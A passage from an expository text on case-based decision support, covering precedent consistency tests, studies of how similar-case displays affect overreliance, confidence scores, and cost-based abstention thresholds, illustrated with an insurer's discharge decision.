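The test cannot include a factor that nobody recorded, but the missing factor may show up as inconsistency in the results. In *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) tested whether the scores that COMPAS gave to 11,671 defendants were consistent, using age, sex, earlier offences and other facts from ProPublica's data. Between 0 and 14 percent of the scores were consistent, depending on the scale and the method.

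They think the most likely reason is that COMPAS uses information missing from the data, such as drug problems. For example, a woman of 30 with one earlier offence might score 5 because she has a serious drug problem, while a woman of 25 with two earlier offences scores 4. The scores look inconsistent if the data omit the drug problem. This explanation is plausible, but a program that scored people arbitrarily could produce equally low figures. A low figure gives a designer reason to look for missing factors, but it doesn't show what they are or whether there are any.

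COMPAS also recommends how closely officers should supervise each offender, based mainly on its own risk scores, which the data do include. With the directions that van Woerkom and colleagues chose, 84 percent of these recommendations were consistent. The figure rose to 100 percent when they replaced the raw scores with the 1-to-10 scores that staff normally see.

That should be impossible, because rounding scores into ten groups can create new conflicts between cases but cannot remove old ones. The cause was an error in the data. One man's raw score of 0.14 had become a 7, while another man's lower score of 0.11 had become an 8. Van Woerkom and colleagues could not establish how this happened. As far as they know, nobody had noticed it in years of research on these data.

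### Precedents as explanations

A program can also use a fortiori reasoning to explain a recommendation it reached in some other way. Conor Nugent, Dónal Doyle and Pádraig Cunningham developed this idea in Ireland in the 2000s. A less similar past case is often more convincing than the most similar one. To justify sending a sick child home, their approach would favour the case of a somewhat sicker child whom doctors also sent home. For the woman in the rehabilitation unit, the equivalent would be a frailer patient who went home on day 17 and did well there. The insurer could not find such a patient in a case base that stores only discharge dates.

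Often no such case exists. Prakken and Ratsma's method, which van Woerkom's dissertation extends, then produces an argument in the style of HYPO. It cites the most similar case from the program's training data, lists the differences, and defends the recommendation against them. Suppose a defendant rated high-risk is older than the person in the cited case, which counts towards low risk. The method can offset this difference with another, such as his having more prior convictions.

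This reply is weaker than an a fortiori argument, because no precedent has settled how many convictions outweigh ten years of age. The method also needs little or no access to the inner workings of the program it explains. It can show that a recommendation fits the training data, but the program may have made that recommendation for other reasons.

Dutch police have used the a fortiori test in a system that helps staff identify fraudulent web shops. Daphne Odekerken and colleagues later extended the theory to shops for which some facts are not known exactly.

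### Consistent and still wrong

A decision that passes the test agrees with earlier decisions, but if those were wrong, the test spreads the mistake. Even if the insurer should never have ended cover for the man of 88, the test still requires it to end cover for every patient who is younger and walks better. Adding cases does not help, because in this model a new precedent never cancels the force of an old one. Courts can overrule a bad precedent, and an insurer would need someone with the authority to remove one.

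The relabelled Broward County data show how little consistency can mean. They are perfectly consistent, and their labels no longer record what anybody did.

The test also takes the facts as given. It can establish that the owner of a secret must win if the defendant bribed an employee, but somebody still has to prove the bribe. It does not solve the problem of proof from group statistics either, since a precedent about another smuggler could not have shown what Shonubi carried.

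Consistency matters more where past decisions define the right answer. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) studied content moderation in three Reddit communities and how two groups of people rated offensive posts. Participants or a language model looked at similar past decisions and marked which ones applied.

In four of the five groups, decisions based on these precedents matched the group's own judgements significantly better than decisions based on written guidelines. The gain was 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for language models. The improvement was significant only when the chosen precedents determined the decision, leaving the decision-maker no room to depart from them. An insurer's past decisions cannot settle whether a patient is fit to go home in the way that a community's view of what is offensive can settle whether a comment breaks its norms.

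### Similar-case search in Chinese courts

Judges in China have a weaker duty. They must look for similar decisions in certain cases, but most of those decisions are not binding. The Supreme People's Court set out this duty in guiding opinions issued on a trial basis in 2020, which define a similar case as one that has a final judgment and resembles the present case in its basic facts, points in dispute and questions of law.

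A judge must search for similar past cases if the current case is going to a meeting of specialist judges or to the court's adjudication committee, if there is no clear or settled rule for it, or if the court's president or a division head asks for a search. The judge starts with the guiding cases selected by the Supreme People's Court, then moves on to that court's other judgments, then those of the provincial high court, and finally those of the next court up and the judge's own court.

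The weight of a similar case depends on its source. Judges should follow a guiding case unless it conflicts with newer law or a newer guiding case has replaced it. They may use other similar cases for reference. If a party relies on a guiding case, the judgment must state whether the court followed it and why. If a party relies on any other case, the court may respond less formally, for example by explaining its view to the party.

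When similar cases conflict, the court may consider which court decided each case and when, and whether an adjudication committee discussed it. Rules from 2021 also place a case under closer supervision if the decision may conflict with similar decisions of the same court or a higher one. Senior judges can then send the case for wider discussion.

In 2024, the Supreme People's Court opened a national database of selected cases and told judges to search it when they hear a case. They may draw on the reasoning in those cases, but the legal basis of a judgment must still come from legislation and judicial interpretations.

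These rules define similarity by topic and leave the judge to work out whether a difference strengthens or weakens the present claim. They are meant to make courts apply the law consistently, so a judge who finds a perfect match must still establish the facts of the present case from its own evidence.

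## How people decide when shown similar cases

Chinese judges sometimes have to explain in writing how they treated a guiding case. But when the insurer's case manager sees a discharge date and some past patients who resemble the woman in the rehabilitation unit, she can accept the date without giving a reason.

Researchers use "overreliance" to mean following a system's recommendation when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, sorts the remedies into two main groups. Some encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves, and others help them understand the system and how reliable it is. Similar cases can serve either purpose or make overreliance worse, depending on which cases the designer shows.

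### Three displays from one case base

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, describe three ways of choosing the cases:

- Justification shows the most similar past case that has the answer the system recommends.
- Neutral decision support shows the most similar case for each possible answer and leaves out the recommendation.
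- Persuasive decision support shows the most similar case for the recommended answer beside the least similar case for the other answer.

Suppose the insurer's system recommends "home by day 17" over "stayed longer". To justify this, it would show the case manager patient A, who went home on day 17.

A neutral display would put A next to patient B, the most similar patient who stayed longer. B was 65 and walked better than A, yet he stayed until day 30. The case manager would probably wonder why, and she would see in B's record that he had pneumonia. She might then ask whether A has it too.

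A persuasive display would replace B with the long-stay patient least like the woman, perhaps a man of 52 with a head injury who could not walk at all. Next to him, A would look almost identical to her, and nothing in the comparison would prompt a question about her lungs.

Liu and colleagues used persuasive displays only to test how well a program's measure of similarity matches people's judgments. They do not recommend these displays for real use because they expect them to cause overreliance. When the program's recommendation is wrong, a persuasive display shows the least similar case from the group the present case belongs to, so the person sees the weakest available evidence for the right answer.

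### What looks similar to a person

All three displays depend on people being able to see the likeness the program found, and often they can't. A neural network that classifies images turns each one into an embedding, and training adjusts the embeddings until they separate the classes well. Two chest X-rays can have nearly the same embedding because of a pattern that no human viewer would notice.

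Liu and colleagues trained a network to do two things at once. One was to classify images correctly. The other was to agree with people about which images look alike. They collected the human judgments by showing crowdworkers a reference image and asking which of two other images resembled it more. Training then reduced this total:

λ × (classification error) + (1 − λ) × max(d(r, p) − d(r, q) + 1, 0)

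Here r is the reference image, p is the image people chose, q is the one they rejected, and d is the distance between two embeddings. The second part is zero when q is at least 1 farther from r than p is. In the main experiments λ was 0.5, which gives the two aims equal weight.

The researchers tried this on photographs of butterflies and moths, with 4,000 judgments from 80 people, and on chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, with 2,000 judgments from 100 people. They then recruited 30 new participants for each kind of display. These participants classified images with the help of one example from each class, without seeing the network's answer. The table shows the share they got right.

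| Examples shown | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia or normal |
|---|---|---|
| Random example from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Neutral, ordinary network | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Neutral, network fitted to human judgments | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Persuasive, ordinary network | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Persuasive, network fitted to human judgments | 97.8% | 90.0% |

The ordinary network classified about 97 percent of images correctly on its own in both tasks. Yet the examples it ranked nearest helped people less than random ones did with the insects, and no more than random ones with the X-rays. A designer therefore can't assume that an accurate program will choose similar cases that help people.

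Fitting the network to human judgments made a large difference, and 79.1 percent is a good result for laypeople. The ordinary network alone still did far better, so the experiment does not show that a person with examples decides better than that network. It also does not show whether people would catch that network's mistakes, since it made so few and the participants did not see its answers.

The 90 percent for the persuasive display needs more caution, because the participants had the same X-rays to classify and the display only made one answer look much better than the other. Another experiment in the same paper shows a more extreme case of this effect. It used drawings of two fictional insect species that differ in head and body size, and a program stood in for the human viewer. In one version, the simulated viewer compared insects only by tail length and texture, which are unrelated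 to species. It chose correctly 75.9 percent of the time with neutral examples from the fitted network and 100 percent of the time with persuasive examples. The persuasive examples led it to the network's answer every time, and the network happened to be always right.

### Cases that did not produce the recommendation

A designer could find convincing examples more easily by keeping the accurate network for the recommendation and using a second network, trained only to imitate human judgments of similarity, to pick the cases. Liu and colleagues advise against this because the display "becomes persuasion rather than justification". The cases would look like the reason for the recommendation although they had played no part in it.

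Suppose the insurer's recommendation comes from a neural network that has learned to rely on the patient's postcode, because past patients from some areas tended to leave early. A separate search then finds patients of the same age with the same fracture. The case manager confirms that the ages and fractures match and approves the recommended date, although the network used neither age nor fracture to choose it.

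Fetching cases after the recommendation does not have to mislead. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) uses a method called twin systems, which extracts the weights a network gives to different features and uses them in an ordinary nearest-case search. The search compares cases on roughly the features that influenced the network's output. How well this works depends on how accurately the extracted weights describe the network.

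Another approach builds the examples into the network itself. For each class, a prototype network called ProtoPNet learns a set of small patches from training images. To classify a photograph of a bird, it measures how similar each part of the photograph is to each stored patch and uses these scores to choose the species. It can then display the matches it used to calculate its answer, such as a head in the photograph beside a similar head from a training image.

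But the network's matches may still make no sense to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, took bird photographs that a ProtoPNet had classified correctly and changed parts of them too slightly for people to see. In one example, the network had matched the bird's head with a stored picture of a head. After the change, it matched the same stored head with the bird's stomach and gave this match a higher score than the original one, though it still named the right species.

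That experiment required deliberate tampering, but the problem in Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment could arise by accident. They compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves faint traces in the image. The network learned to use those traces. When they gave it uncompressed versions of photographs it had matched well, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although the pictures looked the same to a person. The display had shown matching heads and wings, with no sign that compression mattered. A hospital that collects scans from several sources could have the same problem, and its doctors would find a strange match harder to spot in a scan than on a bird.

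Hoffmann and colleagues accept that prototype networks are generally useful and offer their results as a warning. They also found that further training could make the networks more robust, though somewhat less accurate.

*HIVE* (2021) tested how people respond to such explanations. It covered ProtoPNet and a related prototype method, as well as two other kinds of visual explanation, with nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations led people to trust even wrong predictions and did not help them enough to tell which predictions were right.

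*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of that study. Participants had to give fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, which people do inconsistently. They also saw the stored patches sorted by class and without the scores, which is not how the networks use them. The criticism is fair, and it means the participants were not judging the networks' full reasoning. It weakens the finding about trust less, because real users will often see a simplified display too.

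Designers cannot count on professionals to notice when an explanation has little to do with the recommendation. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who work in intensive care in Australia. They showed the clinicians correct warnings that a patient was about to deteriorate, each with two sets of reasons from different explanation methods. For one patient, the first set gave the vital sign that had triggered the alarm as the main reason, and the second set omitted it. The clinicians were not greatly concerned by such discrepancies as long as the warnings were accurate. The explanations listed features instead of similar cases. Because every warning was correct, the interviews do not show how the clinicians would have reacted to a false one.

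A faithful display has to show cases the system used, compared on the same features and with the same weights. The insurer's original system could do this easily because it based its recommendation on 20 patients and could list them all, including the three who stayed longer. Showing only A would be accurate but would hide those three. A neural network trained on thousands of patients cannot list them all, so the display should label the few it shows as illustrations. The person also has to be able to see how the cases are similar, since otherwise she can only trust the system's judgment that they are.

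### Ten oncologists and a relapse score

Doctors at a Madrid hospital had trouble with a display that left the role of its examples unclear. Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023), in *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, asked ten oncologists to think aloud as they looked at a system that predicts whether lung cancer will return. Its developers used the records of 1,348 patients with early-stage cancer, and its predictions were right for 68 percent of 200 test patients.

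The oncologists first saw a relapse score of 61 percent for one patient. The researchers then showed them the explanation, a table comparing the patient with a few "influential" past patients whom the system had picked after making its prediction. All the oncologists also reviewed a second, more complicated case, with the score and explanation shown together.

Seven of the ten said the examples confused or misled them, and only three understood how the explanation worked. One wondered whether the system had compared the patient with the two people on the screen or with a bigger group, and said two would be far too few. The same oncologist rejected the prediction for the complicated patient because the past patient shown with it had received a different type of treatment and surgery. Another wanted to know which characteristics had raised the risk, and complained that the table only repeated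 information doctors had entered themselves.

Most of the oncologists also found a percentage score alone insufficient, and one said that everything became clearer once the examples appeared.

This was a small study at one hospital, with two mock-up screens and no training in how to read them. It recorded first impressions and did not test whether the examples led to worse decisions. Still, doctors will give a score too little weight if they think it rests on two patients, and too much if they think the whole database consists of close matches like those on the screen.

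One oncologist also noticed that the table lacked important information. It listed "cardiopathy", or heart disease, which could mean a very serious condition or a well-controlled irregular heartbeat. The doctor objected because of this vague entry, and would have had nothing to prompt the objection if the table had left out heart disease altogether.

### Examples that make errors look reasonable

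Mark Keane, who had worked on the steel-mill system Déjà Vu, later took part in a series of experiments on how examples affect people's judgment of a program's mistakes. In *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) asked participants to rate whether a network had read handwritten digits correctly, and showed some of them similar digits from the network's training data.

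According to Ford and Keane's summary of the results, people who saw the examples rated wrong readings as more correct than people who did not. They still recognised these readings as wrong, and the examples did not change their ratings of right readings. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports the same effect in two experiments with 349 participants. It also found that people trusted the network less once its error rate exceeded 4 percent, so the examples did not stop them from noticing that it was unreliable.

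Suppose someone writes a 9 with an open top, and the network classifies it as a 4. If the screen then shows three similar open-topped 4s, viewers can see why the network made the mistake. Most people can still recognize the 9, so they are unlikely to believe the network's answer. The risk of believing a wrong answer is greater when viewers cannot tell what the right one is.

Highlighting the areas of an image that mattered most to the network's classification did not remove the effect. In *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023), 163 participants judged 24 misclassified images, half of them with boxes around those areas. For a group of ambiguous images, the boxes raised the average correctness rating slightly, from 2.83 to 3.04.

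Ford and Keane tested the role of expertise by asking 96 English speakers to judge readings of ordinary digits and of digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India. Before each part, participants saw a standard version of every digit. They then saw each reading with three similar examples. In each script, 9 of the 21 readings were wrong.

People identified 77 percent of the errors with the familiar digits and only 43 percent with the Kannada ones. They spent about 15 seconds on an error in either script. When the system read a digit correctly, they rated the helpfulness of the examples at 4.77 out of 5 on average with the familiar digits and 4.37 with the Kannada ones. When it misread a digit, the averages were 3.49 with the familiar digits and 3.71 with the Kannada ones. Their trust in the system did not differ significantly between the scripts.

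Everyone in this study saw examples, so it can't show whether people would have done better or worse without them. It does show that the examples did not make up for a lack of expertise. Someone who grew up with Kannada digits knows how far the shape of a 3 can vary before it becomes another number, and a beginner does not learn this from three examples. The insurer's case manager may be in a similar position. She can see that A and the woman are both over 80 and have the same fracture, but a doctor who has treated such patients knows which of their differences could matter.

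### Examples that exposed errors

Other experiments found that similar cases helped people resist bad advice. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) gave 26 participants one of two tasks. Half judged from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the others guessed someone's profession from an online biography.

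Each participant first judged 16 people without help, then judged the same 16 with an AI prediction. For eight of the 16, the screen showed how much each feature or word had contributed to the prediction. For the other eight, it showed the two most similar people in the training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. The AI was wrong about 6 of the 16, more often than usual, so that the researchers could study how people handled its errors.

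With feature weights, participants were right 60.6 percent of the time on incomes and 64.4 percent on professions, close to the 61.1 and 60.0 percent they had scored alone. With similar cases, they were right 71.1 and 71.2 percent of the time, better than the AI's 62.5 percent. Copying the most similar person's true answer could not have produced these scores, because it would have been right only 63 percent of the time for incomes in general and 60 percent for professions.

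Adding up the counts for both tasks shows where the difference came from.

| Explanation shown | AI right: person alone | AI right: with AI | AI wrong: person alone | AI wrong: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | 73% | 88% | 40% | 21% |
| Two similar cases | 68% | 88% | 49% | 44% |

Both types of explanation let people benefit from the AI when it was right. When it was wrong, people shown feature weights gave up about half of their correct answers, while those shown similar cases kept most of theirs.

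The layout was part of the reason. One participant complained that coloured highlights in the biographies made them "think less". The similar cases were separate from the text, so people could read the biography first. People could also learn from the cases. The AI classified one person as a teacher, but a participant noticed that the person's biography mentioned "sophisticated" art venues, as did those of the two similar people, who were both professors. The person was also a professor.

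Seeing the AI fail on the similar cases helped participants most. In 23 decisions, the AI was wrong about the present person and both similar people, and participants correctly overrode it in 20. The AI was never wrong about both similar people when it was right about the present one, so in this experiment, treating two errors on similar people as a warning would have produced no false alarms.

Without that warning, participants got only 9 of 33 decisions right when the AI was wrong about the present person but right about both similar people, and 5 of 22 when it was wrong about one of the two.

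Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. They had few participants, most of them highly educated and experienced with machine learning, and asking people to think aloud probably made them pay closer attention than they would at work. The breakdown by warning also covers few decisions, several made by the same people.

The size of the effect is uncertain, but the insurer could copy the display and show the case manager, for each similar past patient, the date the system would have recommended next to what happened. If the system often fails for patients like the woman, the case manager would be able to see that.

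The system's record on similar patients would not help if the system fails only for this patient. If A and the other similar patients had no pneumonia and went home when predicted, that record would look excellent, and the case manager would be in the same position as Chen's participants who got 9 out of 33 right. The record would be worse than useless if those patients had left only because the system had recommended ending their cover.

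### Why the results differ

Chen and colleagues note that other researchers have found conflicting results. Wang and Yin found that similar cases were worse than feature weights at helping people decide when to rely on an AI, while several other studies found that examples made errors easier to detect. The studies used different tasks and kinds of examples, and both seem to matter.

In the income task, nobody could tell from a profile alone what the person earned. The similar cases supplied facts participants did not have, and most adults know enough about jobs and education to judge which differences between two people are likely to affect pay. With ordinary digits, people could already see the right answer, so the examples added little and could only make a wrong reading look more excusable. With Kannada digits, people needed help but could not judge which similarities mattered. The butterfly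 and X-ray results also fit this explanation, because groups shown examples from the network fitted to human judgments did much better than groups shown examples from the ordinary network.

The choice of cases also mattered. In the digit experiments, participants saw the training images that had influenced the network's reading, and such images tend to support that reading. The income display showed the true answer for each similar person whether or not it supported the prediction, as a neutral display is designed to do, so it could reveal evidence against the AI.

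Clinicians may find examples easy to understand without getting better at spotting bad advice. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies of how explanations affect clinicians' trust. Five found that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and two found that the result depended on the explanation. More trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable. Every study had at least a moderate risk of bias.

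One of those studies, by Naiseh and colleagues, compared four kinds of explanation from a system that advised 41 doctors and pharmacists on chemotherapy prescriptions. Participants found similar cases and statements of what would have changed the recommendation easier to understand than the other two kinds. They were more inclined to accept advice that came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong advice. Rosenbacke and colleagues report this last result for explanations in general, so it does not show whether similar cases alone helped them do so.

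An earlier interview study by the same team suggests why explanations may not help. Some clinicians skipped them because reading them took time or seemed unnecessary. Others looked at them only to confirm what they already thought. A neutral display is harder to skip because it gives no recommendation to accept, but a busy case manager might well prefer a system that just gives her a date.

### Letting the expert change the search

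The displays described so far give people a fixed set of cases. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making* (2019) studied what happens when experts can change that set. Pathologists often look up tissue images from past patients to help diagnose a new patient, but a program may rate two images as similar based on features irrelevant to the diagnosis. The researchers built tools that let pathologists specify which kind of similarity mattered at that moment.

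In two evaluations, pathologists found more useful images with these tools and preferred them to an ordinary search screen. Their diagnoses were no less accurate. The pathologists also trusted the program more, although the researchers do not claim that accuracy improved.

The pathologists also used the tools in a way the designers had not planned. They changed the search to see how the program responded, which helped them work out whether a puzzling result came from the program's mistake or their own.

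A doctor at the rehabilitation unit could use such a tool to check whether pneumonia affects the length of stay, but she would have to think of pneumonia herself. She could search for similar patients without it, then for similar patients with it. If the second group stayed two weeks longer, she would know that the discharge date depends on the state of the woman's lungs and could examine her before anyone set the date.

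It is harder to test whether people notice a missing fact than whether they notice a wrong answer. Chen's participants saw the whole profile or biography, and Ford and Keane's saw the whole digit. They judged the program's answer, and no one removed a decisive fact to see whether they would ask for it. Researchers could test this by giving case managers a file with no entry for pneumonia and counting how many asked about it with each of the three displays.

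The neutral display is most likely to prompt the question, because it shows a patient who left early beside one who stayed, which encourages the viewer to look for the difference. Whether this works still depends on what the insurer recorded. If B's file did not mention his pneumonia, the case manager would see only that a younger man who walked better had stayed 13 days longer, and would have to guess why.

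## Confidence scores, sufficiency thresholds and abstention

The case manager would have less to guess if the system could detect when its evidence was thin. It could then abstain, meaning that it would give no recommendation and would either request more evidence or pass the case to a person. To do this, it needs a measure of the evidence and a sufficiency threshold, which is the minimum level the designer sets in advance. Designers have proposed many measures, and a measure that detects one weakness can miss another completely.

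### Disagreement and distance

The simplest checks use only the cases that the search returned. William Cheetham worked on them from the 1990s. *System and method for estimating a measure of confidence in a match* (Cuddihy and Cheetham, 1998), a General Electric patent, describes a confidence function that a program derives from all the stored cases and then applies to new matches. Cheetham writes in *Case-Based Reasoning with Confidence* (2000) that the purpose is to let users know when they should and shouldn't use a result.

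His method starts from indicators, which are simple facts about the retrieved cases. The table shows five indicators for two invented patients. One is the woman in the rehabilitation unit, and the other has a rare bone disease and resembles nobody in the case base.

| Indicator | Woman with a hip fracture | Patient with a rare bone disease |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the closest case that supports the recommendation | 0.94 | 0.41 |
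| Number of supporting cases among the 20 retrieved | 17 | 17 |
| Share of supporting cases | 85% | 85% |
| Average similarity of the supporting cases | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Sum of their similarities | 15.0 | 6.0 |

The two patients have the same share of supporting cases but very different similarities.

Gates, Kisby and Leake (2019), in *CBR Confidence as a Basis for Confidence in Black Box Systems*, explain how Cheetham turns indicators into a confidence score. A decision tree, a program that learns a series of yes-or-no questions from data, first picks the indicators that best predict whether a solution is correct. The method then removes each stored case in turn, predicts its outcome from the rest, and records the value of each chosen indicator and the size of the error. For each indicator, a curve through these points gives the typical error at each value. An error below 5 percent corresponds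 to a confidence between 0.75 and 1, an error of 5 to 10 percent to one between 0.5 and 0.75, and a larger error to one below 0.5. The final score is the average confidence across the chosen indicators.

Suppose the typical error is 4 percent for stored patients whose supporting cases had an average similarity of 0.88, and 8 percent for those with 85 percent agreement. If confidence falls evenly within each band, these errors give confidence scores of 0.80 and 0.60. The recommendation for the woman scores their average, 0.70.

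This calculation does not include the condition of her lungs. The score would also be high if past patients had left on day 17 because their cover ended, since their stays would then be easy to predict.

Gates and colleagues tested whether such a score could serve as a second opinion on a neural network. They trained a network and a simple case-based program on each of four public datasets, which ranged from 209 to 4,137 cases. They then measured the rank correlation between the score and the network's error, because a useful score should be highest where the error is smallest.

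Cheetham's score alone had almost no relation to the network's errors in three of the four datasets, but a very strong one in the largest. A weighted average of four quantities was more dependable, with a very strong correlation in two datasets and a weak to moderate one in the others. The weights were 3 for the closeness of the two systems' answers, 3 for the network's overall accuracy, 1.5 for how much of the problem space the case base could handle, and 0.25 for Cheetham's score.

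Raising Cheetham's score from 0 to 1 changes the weighted average by only 0.03. The network's overall accuracy and the reach of the case base are the same for every case in a test, so they cannot affect which answers rank as more reliable. The ranking must therefore depend almost entirely on whether the two systems gave similar answers.

Checking whether two different methods disagree takes little extra work, and disagreement can warn of errors even when the main system is poor. In one dataset, only 9.4 percent of the network's answers were acceptable, yet the weighted average ranked its errors very well. But both systems learned from the same records, so if those records omit pneumonia, a neural network and a case-based program can agree on day 17 and both be wrong about the woman.

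### Gaps in the case base

Confidence scores appear only once a patient has arrived. A designer can look for weak spots earlier by examining the case base itself.

*Remembering To Forget* (Smyth and Keane, 1995) defines the coverage of a case as the set of problems it can solve, and the reachability of a problem as the set of cases that can solve it. Nobody can list every future problem, so Smyth and Keane estimate both by checking which stored cases could solve which others. They call a case pivotal if no other case can solve it. If patient B is the only stored patient with both a hip fracture and pneumonia, his case is probably pivotal, and without it the system would have no guide to such patients.

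Their experiment shows how easily a system can lose these cases. A program that valued houses began with 50 cases, which were enough to solve all 160 test problems. It added new cases until it held 75, and then had to delete one for each it added. When it deleted cases at random, the share of problems it could solve fell to 86 percent. When it deleted the cases that saved the least time, the share fell to 80 percent, because some rarely used cases were the only ones that could solve an unusual problem. A policy that deleted pivotal cases last kept the share at 100 percent.

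The insurer could also count how many stored patient cases can guide the decision about the current patient, and abstain if there is only one. This works as long as the stored cases resemble future patients, which Smyth and Keane explicitly assume. A case base from before the pneumonia outbreak does not meet this assumption.

*Understanding Dubious Future Problems* (Mülâyim and Arcos, 2008) describes a program that tries to find gaps without relying on that assumption. The program invents problems and has the case-based system solve them. It keeps those with low-confidence answers and combines and alters their features to produce more. It stays within a set distance of the stored cases, because low confidence is expected for a problem unlike any of them. It then searches around each weak spot and labels it by the stored cases nearby.

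| Pattern | Stored cases near the invented problem |
|---|---|
| Hole | All have the answer that the system gives |
| Stranger | All share one answer, which differs from the system's |
| Lost | They have two or more answers, none of them the system's |
| Border | They have two answers, one of them the system's |
| Shaky terrain | They have three or more answers, one of them the system's |
| Outer limit | There is only one, and it has the system's answer |

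The labels help a designer decide how to fix the system. Near a border, adding more cases might show where one answer changes to the other. A case labelled a stranger suggests a fault in how the system reuses old answers.

*Predicting Dubiosity in CBR Systems* (Mülâyim and Arcos, 2010) reports a small test of the search on records of 100 animals in seven classes. The opening search found an average of 6 to 29 weak spots, depending on the settings, and the wider search brought the total to between 108 and 243. A longer or wider search tended to find more, so the count is a poor measure of a case base's quality. The invented animals also have no recorded class, so the test cannot show whether the low-confidence answers were wrong.

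In their test, Mülâyim and Arcos allowed "not supplied" as a value for every feature, so the program could generate problems with missing information. An insurer with a field for pneumonia could do the same and check whether confidence falls when the field is blank. If confidence stays high, the confidence measure needs repair. This check requires the field, because without it the program would never generate a patient with pneumonia.

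### A threshold from the costs of error

Someone has to set a threshold before a confidence score can determine a decision, and that threshold should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

Suppose that wrongly ending the woman's care is four times as bad as an unneeded stay. Give the unneeded stay a cost of 1 and the wrongful ending a cost of 4, and let p be the probability that she is ready to go home by day 17. Ending cover does harm only if she is not ready, so its expected cost is 4(1 − p). Continuing wastes money only if she is ready, so its expected cost is p. Ending is at least as good when

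4(1 − p) ≤ p, which means p ≥ 0.8

More generally, if a wrongful ending is r times as bad as an unneeded stay, the threshold is r / (r + 1). A ratio of 1 gives 0.5, and a ratio of 9 gives 0.9. The insurer's figure of 0.85 is above the threshold at a ratio of 4, which gives 0.8, but below it at any ratio above about 5.7.

Choosing the ratio is therefore part of the decision, and the insurer is poorly suited to make that choice alone, because it pays for an unneeded stay while the woman suffers most of the harm if she goes home ill. The figure of 0.85 also needs caution. It is the share of past patients who had left by day 17, so using it for p assumes that they were all ready to leave.

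Even a correctly set single threshold leaves out the option of gathering more evidence. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gives doctors two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, tests first between the two, and treats without further tests above the upper one. Both thresholds depend on the treatment's benefits and risks and on the test's reliability and risks.

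Suppose a doctor's examination would show for certain whether the woman is ready, and carries a loss of 0.2 on the same scale. Examining her is then the best choice whenever p is between 0.2 and 0.95. At p = 0.85, the expected loss is 0.60 for ending cover, 0.85 for continuing it and 0.20 for examining her. The recommendation passed the threshold of 0.8 only because that threshold was calculated as if nobody could examine her.

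At this probability, the insurer does better by skipping a perfect examination only if it costs more than 0.60, or three-fifths of the cost of an unneeded stay. A real examination can be wrong, so it is worthwhile over a narrower range.

### How much 17 out of 20 supports

The probability of 0.85 comes from 20 people, so chance could easily have moved it. The Wilson interval, a standard way to allow for this with small samples, contains every true rate that would not make the observed share surprising. At the 95 percent level, a rate q belongs in the interval if

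|0.85 − q| ≤ 1.96 × √(q(1 − q) / 20)

The interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.95, so the true rate could be well below 0.8 even though the insurer saw 85 percent. If the insurer required the whole interval to lie above 0.8, it would need roughly 250 patients with the same 85 percent rate. To find that many, it would have to include people less like her.

That requirement is stricter than the cost calculation. Suppose the insurer treats every true rate as equally likely before it looks at the records. After 17 of 20, its probability for the next patient is 18/22, or 0.82, which is still above the 0.8 threshold. There is a 37 percent chance that the true rate is below 0.8, but the higher possible rates offset this in the average. So if nobody could learn anything more and the decision could not wait, the width of the interval would be no reason to keep paying. The width is useful because it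 shows that more evidence could change the answer.

The formula behind the interval from 0.64 to 0.95 treats the 20 patients as independent random draws from a group to which the woman also belongs. But the search picked the closest matches on a few features, so the sample isn't random. The patients may not be independent either, because those on the same ward share staff, infections and discharge policies. If the 20 contain only as much information as 10 independent patients, the interval widens to between 0.54 and 0.96.

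More seriously, the interval accounts only for chance, not for past patients who left because their insurance cover ended, or for an illness that has reached the unit since those patients were treated.

### The chance that a missing fact would reverse the decision

Same-decision probability addresses that gap directly. It is the probability that the decision would stay the same if someone found out what is now unknown. Darwiche and Choi introduced it in 2010, and Choi, Xue and Darwiche gave this formal definition in 2012:

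SDP = Σₕ [P(d | e, h) ≥ T] × P(h | e)

Here d is the claim behind the decision, e is the evidence on file and T is the threshold. Each h is one possible state of the unknown facts. The term in square brackets equals 1 if the probability of d would still reach T in that state, and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore adds up the probabilities of the states in which the decision would stay the same.

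Suppose the woman has a 0.3 probability of pneumonia. Without it, she would be home by day 17 with probability 0.95, and with it the probability is 0.62. The average is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.62 = 0.85

The current probability passes the threshold of 0.8. A negative test would raise it to 0.95 and leave the decision unchanged. A positive test would lower the probability to 0.62 and reverse the decision. The test has a 30 percent chance of being positive, so the same-decision probability is 0.7.

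A probability's distance from the threshold does not show whether further evidence could change the decision. Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014), in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, compare two versions of a network that detects computer intrusions with four sensors, two of which have given a reading. The threshold is 0.5, and the probability of an intrusion is 0.775 in one version and 0.599 in the other. The same-decision probability, which is the chance that the decision would stay the same after the other two sensors were read, is 0.781 in the first version. It is 1 in the second, because no reading from those sensors could bring the probability of an intrusion below the threshold.

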